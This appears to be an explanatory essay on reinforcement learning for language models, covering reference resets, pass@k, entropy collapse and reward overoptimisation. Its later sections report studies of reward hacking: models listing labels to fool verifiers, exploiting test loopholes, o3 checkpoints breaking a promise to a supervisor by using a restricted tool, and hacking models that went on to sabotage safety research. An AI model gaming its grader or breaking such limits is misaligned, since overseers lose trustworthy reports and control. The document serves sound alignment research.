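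This guarantee holds for linear softmax policies, in which a fixed set of features describes each prompt and response and training adjusts only the weights on them. The reward must also be linear in those features. The bandits above fit these assumptions, so resets provably avoid the exponential wait for them. In a real language model, training changes the features too. The theory also treats each response as a single action that ends the task, so it does not cover agents that act over many turns.

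The proven role of clipping is smaller than its popularity suggests. Huang and colleagues show that, in a version of PPO with both resets and clipping, clipping limits the number of samples needed when probability ratios become large. They leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage. They also prove guarantees for simplified versions of the method behind the Kimi language models. This method fits the logarithm of the ratio between the new and current policies to the reward minus a baseline. The current policy acts as a moving reference, even though the objective has no explicit KL penalty.

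In the second bandit, resetting every 100 updates with β = 1.28 cut the number of updates needed to reach an expected reward of 0.99 from 7,364 to 2,911. Resetting every 10 updates cut it to 520. Frequent resets leave less time to solve each round accurately, so the theorem's requirement may be stricter than necessary in practice.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything that its base model couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is average accuracy, while pass@k at large k shows what the model can solve given many attempts.

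Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model's average success rate is 55%. Training still improved its objective, because expected reward is pass@1 and contains no term for keeping rare solutions.

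Yue and colleagues compared base models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion, with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics. All got the same prompts without worked examples. The trained models solved more problems on every benchmark when given one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. The researchers reached the same conclusion from similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning, which started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models.

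A model can guess a numerical answer correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's strength on these problems.

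The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger teacher, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest longer training and better exploration as ways to overcome the limit.

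ProRL (2025) took up the first suggestion, using prolonged training that periodically resets the reference, and argues that such training can expand what a model is able to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for graded training.

More recent results show trained models ahead at small k. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,000 maths problems for 400 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over ten runs.

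| Benchmark | Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Base | 1.2 | 4.9 | 13.0 |
| AIME 2026 | GRPO | 6.8 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Base | 3.1 | 9.7 | 21.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | GRPO | 8.0 | 17.9 | 31.7 |

The gap in percentage points is still growing at 16 attempts, but Yue and colleagues saw the base models overtake at larger numbers of attempts. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute their finding.

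Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A softmax model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts even random tokens would solve any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their base models having succeeded within a practical number of attempts, 128 to 1,024. If a model needs a billion attempts to solve a problem, training that makes it succeed routinely has added something useful, even though the solution already had a positive probability.

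Sharpening can also let a model solve problems that it practically couldn't solve before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time. A test on problems that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts can't detect this kind of gain.

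### Entropy loss

Training usually makes a model's responses less varied, and researchers track this through entropy. A rapid fall, or entropy collapse, leaves little variety from which to learn. Petrenko and colleagues show that, for small updates and under a simplifying assumption about the scores, the change in entropy is proportional to

−E[A(a) × (log π(a) − average log π) × π(a)]

Entropy therefore falls when the actions with high advantages are already the likely ones. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.33. Rewarding the likely token until it reaches 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while rewarding the rare one until it reaches 0.2 raises it to 0.50. A good base model tends to favour correct answers already, so training usually lowers entropy.

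Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, reach a similar result without assuming a separate logit for each action. They also explain why entropy falls under GRPO even though its advantages average to zero within each group. In their measurements, Qwen3 was consistently more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, so reinforcing the correct responses lowered entropy by more than discouraging the wrong ones raised it. A reinforced solution then turns up more often in later samples, which raises its probability further.

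Repeated updates on one batch make entropy fall faster. Petrenko and colleagues found that leave-one-out REINFORCE, which uses fresh samples, kept more entropy than PPO-style methods in most settings. They also show that if every probability ratio stays within PPO's usual limit of 20%, entropy can fall by at most 20% per batch. But ten such falls would remove almost 90% of it, and clipping doesn't strictly enforce the limit. DAPO's higher upper limit kept entropy stable in their experiments.

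Across training runs, checkpoints tended to have higher test accuracy when entropy had been higher up to that point. Runs of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld that lost entropy early did much worse than runs that kept it steady. Entropy near the end mattered little if it had been similar for most of the run. The correlation doesn't prove that entropy caused the gains, but Petrenko and colleagues also tested two ways to control entropy directly. REPO changes the advantages to hold entropy near a target, and ADAPO adjusts the two clipping limits during training. These gave the best results among methods that reuse samples and closed the gap to training on fresh samples. The resulting models were also easier to train further on new tasks.

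Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, filters the samples instead. It drops responses with positive advantages when entropy is below a chosen range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is above it. If one of four sampled answers is correct and entropy is too low, the update only makes the three wrong answers less likely. The probability they lose spreads over all other responses, right or wrong. The filtered update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, so the usual convergence theorems don't apply.

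A target that starts high and falls slowly in a straight line worked best. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and training kept improving results for up to four times as long. Pass@32 on the 2025 AIME was 50% higher than with the baseline method. Because that comparison is with another trained model, it shows that Entrocraft preserves useful variety, but not whether training can go beyond the base model.

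Entropy can be high when a model writes many different wrong answers, and it is zero when the model always gives the same right answer, so high entropy doesn't reliably indicate good coverage. Entropy is popular partly because it is easy to measure, while measuring coverage requires knowing which responses are best and sampling enough to find them.

### What practitioners do about it

The natural policy gradient could, in theory, directly fix the slow learning of rare responses, but it is impractical for large language models because it uses a Fisher matrix, which would have 16 billion billion entries for a model with 4 billion parameters. Practitioners instead try to keep useful responses likely enough to be sampled.

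Supervised warm-up is the most common measure. InstructGPT's training began with human-written responses, and the NarrativeQA results suggest why this helps even with few examples. Imitation can raise the probability of a response the model would never have sampled, which policy gradients can't do.

A larger group is more likely to contain at least one correct response. If the success rate is 1%, the chance is 8% for a group of 8, 47% for a group of 64, and 92% for a group of 256. The compute needed to generate the responses grows in proportion to the group size, and at a success rate of one in a million, even a group of 256 almost always contains no correct response.

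For such problems, graded difficulty is more promising. In the 20-step problem above, showing the model the first 15 steps leaves five to complete, which raises the base model's chance of success from one in a million to one in 32. Training can then reveal fewer steps as the model improves. Huang and colleagues summarise several recent theorems showing that, in some models of reasoning, learning a long problem directly takes exponentially many samples, while hints or a staged curriculum reduce the number to a polynomial. Another result shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a similar progression without anyone fixing the order.

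Rewards can also be flat among correct responses, because a right-or-wrong check gives them all the same score. Zheng and colleagues add a bonus for correct responses whose gradients at the model's output layer resemble those of an expert solution. The bonus added less than 9% to training time and improved results over GRPO on competition mathematics. It also favours the expert's method. On six problems with several valid approaches, solutions that used that method had 3.5 times the similarity score of those that used a different one.

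Developers were already resetting the reference before the theory appeared. According to Huang and colleagues, those behind ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 did so periodically, in ProRL's case because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference had begun to dominate the objective and slow learning. However, practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which is far from the nearly exact solutions that the theorem assumes.

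When the reward comes from a learned model, moving the reference means that the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is reliable. Fifty exact rounds at β = 1 take the policy as far from the base model as a single round at β = 0.02. *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference whenever it retrains the reward model, so that the scores can remain reliable on the text the policy now writes.

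## Does a high reward show what a model has learned?

Suppose a trained policy averages a reward of 0.99 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then at most 2% of its runs earned 0.5 or less, because a larger share would pull the average below 0.99. Little else follows from the average, which doesn't show whether the reward measured the right thing, how the policy earned it, or what the policy does on inputs it wasn't trained on.

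Three gaps can separate a trained model from the one its developers wanted:

- The optimisation gap lies between the policy that training reached and the best policy for the given reward.
- The specification gap lies between the given reward and what people wanted.
- The generalisation gap lies between behaviour on training inputs and behaviour elsewhere.

The convergence theorems concern only the optimisation gap, because J is an average of the given reward over the training inputs.

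### Equal rewards, opposite behaviour

Situations that never occur in training contribute nothing to the gradient. Training still changes a neural network's behaviour in them, because the network uses the same parameters in every situation, but the reward doesn't measure the effect of that change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been there.

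A policy with only two parameters can reproduce this. The agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = u + vc, and c is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The parameter u is a tendency to go right wherever the coin is, and v is a tendency to follow the coin. In training c is always 1, so expected reward has the same slope in u and v, and both grow by the same amount.

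| Agent | u, v at the start | u, v after training | Goes right in training | Goes right when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 4, 2 | 99.8% | 88% |
| B | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 99.8% | 12% |

The two agents earn the same reward at every point in training. More training on the same levels would never remove their starting tendencies, because it adds the same amount to u and v and so leaves the difference between them unchanged. A better optimiser wouldn't help either, but adding a few levels with the coin on the left would.

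### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that try to maximise reward, although researchers often describe it that way. Reward enters a policy gradient update as a number that multiplies the score function, so its role is to change the policy. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever makes it recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot doesn't need to represent the reward for this to happen, let alone value it more than a clean floor.

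Turner also argues that convergence theorems don't show that a trained policy will learn to seize control of its reward signal. REINFORCE in a bandit is certain to find the best action eventually, and that would be seizing control if doing so gave the most reward, but the guarantee requires unlimited sampling. If a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance per run of tampering with its reward, ten million training runs have only a 1% chance of including even one case.

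The usual answer is that training selects for whatever earns reward, by any route. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) applies this idea to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A motive to write correct code wouldn't earn the most reward, because the agent could earn more by also satisfying tests that are wrong. Several other motives would earn the maximum, including a desire for reward itself, a long-term goal that good performance happens to serve, and a set of narrow habits that together cover every training task. Reward alone can't distinguish between these motives, so the outcome also depends on which patterns the network starts with or learns most easily.

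Turner had anticipated part of this reply by comparing training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. The behavioural selection model is compatible with that point, since it doesn't predict that the motive leading to the most reward always becomes dominant.

The update rule partly supports each side. A language model's written reasoning is part of its sampled response, so the bandit formula applies to ways of reasoning as well as to answers. Suppose 1% of responses begin by working out what the grader will check and earn 0.9 on average, while the rest earn 0.7. If a separate logit controls that opening, its slope is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.702), or about 0.002, which is small but positive, so training makes the opening more common. If both kinds of response earned 0.7, the slope would be zero. Reasoning about the grader therefore becomes more common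 only if the model already does it sometimes and it earns more reward than just doing the task, which is most likely when the grader has flaws. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay had not analysed pretrained language models. Their training text includes a lot about rewards and graders, so they can produce such reasoning from the first update.

The gradient also strengthens signals that were present but unused, if they would have made a rewarded action more likely. Agent A above started with v = 0, so the coin had no influence on its choices, yet v grew as fast as u. This contradicts one popular version of Turner's claim, that reward strengthens the computations that led to the action. Turner corrected the essay on this point in November 2022. In deep networks, where one parameter's effect often passes through others, pathways already in use may still get the larger updates.

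Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether the reasoning behind a good answer affects what a model learns from it. They asked a model for code using a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on a faulty test, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained on the remaining 146 with the encouraging prompt removed. This was supervised training, but its gradient has the same form as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for each retained solution. Cheating still became more common in GPT-4o. About a third of the retained reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests, so training had reinforced that intention along with the honest answers. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training, though still more than after ordinary training on honest solutions. The experiment shows that a model can learn from the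 written reasoning as well as the answer, but it is weaker evidence about computation inside the network.

### A direct test for reward-seeking

Good behaviour in training can't show whether a model follows its grader or its developers, because the two usually agree. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created a conflict by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If the copies behave differently, beliefs about the grader must be influencing what they do.

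They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task then turns out to be impossible without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
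|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, which used harmless choices such as the style of quotation marks, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while the influence of other authorities stayed fairly flat. The increase varied between evaluations. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its usual rate, so the documents did more than change the model's beliefs about the grader.

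The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that a Kimi K2.5 model with a weaker cheating habit shifted far less.

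These results show that some trained policies represent the grader and act on that representation. They don't show that any model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately also includes models that seek approval as a means to something else. Turner's narrower point, that a high reward doesn't by itself imply such a policy, still holds.

### When better optimisation gives worse results

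A better optimiser closes the optimisation gap, but if the reward has a flaw, it can widen the distance between what the policy does and what people want. Suppose a model has three kinds of response, and a reward model badly overrates one of them:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 2 | 0 |

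The exact solution for training with a KL penalty, given earlier, shows how the policy changes as the penalty weight β shrinks and the reward has more influence.

| β | Probability of the exploit | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 9.4% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 1.35 | 0.42 |
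| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.005 |

The score increases with each row of the table, but the true reward peaks and then falls sharply. A policy that never sampled the exploit and got stuck on the good response would be far better for users than the policy that maximizes the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n sampling. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

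If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

PPO: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the PPO formula, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

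Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. In these experiments, a KL penalty had only the effect of stopping early, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. If that error has the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. A decline requires another kind of error, such as a hugely inflated score for a rare response.

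Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO formula also fits methods like DPO when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their simplified setting, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. If the policy's divergence from the starting model is at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most

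σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The divergence part holds because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K). The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the two parts are equal at a divergence of 7.6, and the gain can't exceed 3.9σ. Moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, but it can exploit the proxy's errors. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

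In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Log M explained 99.0%, but √(log M) was a better fit for larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, so they don't directly test policy gradient training or human preferences.

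Aouad and colleagues also describe a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, who called two rewards unhackable if improving one can never worsen the other. This condition is very restrictive because, unless one of the rewards is trivial, both must rank all policies in the same order.

### Automatic checks have loopholes too

Replacing a reward model with a program removes the reward model's errors, but the program may still check the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes this failure in tasks that require a model to infer a general rule, for example that trains carrying red cars go east. Models trained on automatic checks stopped inferring rules and instead listed the right label for each train. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the output matched the given cases.

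Exploiting a flawed reward in this way is called reward hacking. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its training tasks were audited in advance but still needed 305 fixes across 114 task repositories during the run. One public coding environment exposed the correct solution through the project's version history, so a model could have earned full reward by copying it. Another revealed the names of hidden tests.

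### When reward hacking changes other behaviour

For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding environments with exploitable loopholes, taken from Anthropic's production training. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. Telling the model during training that this kind of hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, largely prevented these other behaviors, although the model still hacked.

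Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with an open model, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions couldn't pass, and described possible hacks in the prompt. In the runs where the model learned to hack, the hacking rate reached nearly 100%, and scores on tests of broader misbehaviour rose at the same time. When the prompt permitted hacking, these scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to hack.

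The reward and the hacks were the same in both conditions, so the reward can't explain the difference. The update made hacking more likely in a particular context, and that context determined which other behaviour changed.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same permission before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will generalise.

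Other documents worked as intended. They linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model didn't have before, and learning to hack then made its moral judgements more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested one model in one environment, with four or five runs per condition.

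The wider effects don't always appear. Versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat on varied coding tasks but showed almost no change on tests of broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny also report that an earlier replication with other models found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

Whether learned hacking carries over to new kinds of loophole also depends on the base model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trains models on coding problems with some of 26 kinds of loophole and tests them on others. Qwen models became better at exploiting the unfamiliar loopholes only when the prompt asked them to hack, while gpt-oss models improved whether or not it did.

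Fixing the reward means developers don't have to rely on how hacking generalises. When Jose and Stastny patched every loophole in their environment and trained the same model on it, the model didn't learn to hack, and its misalignment scores didn't rise as they had in the models that learned to hack.
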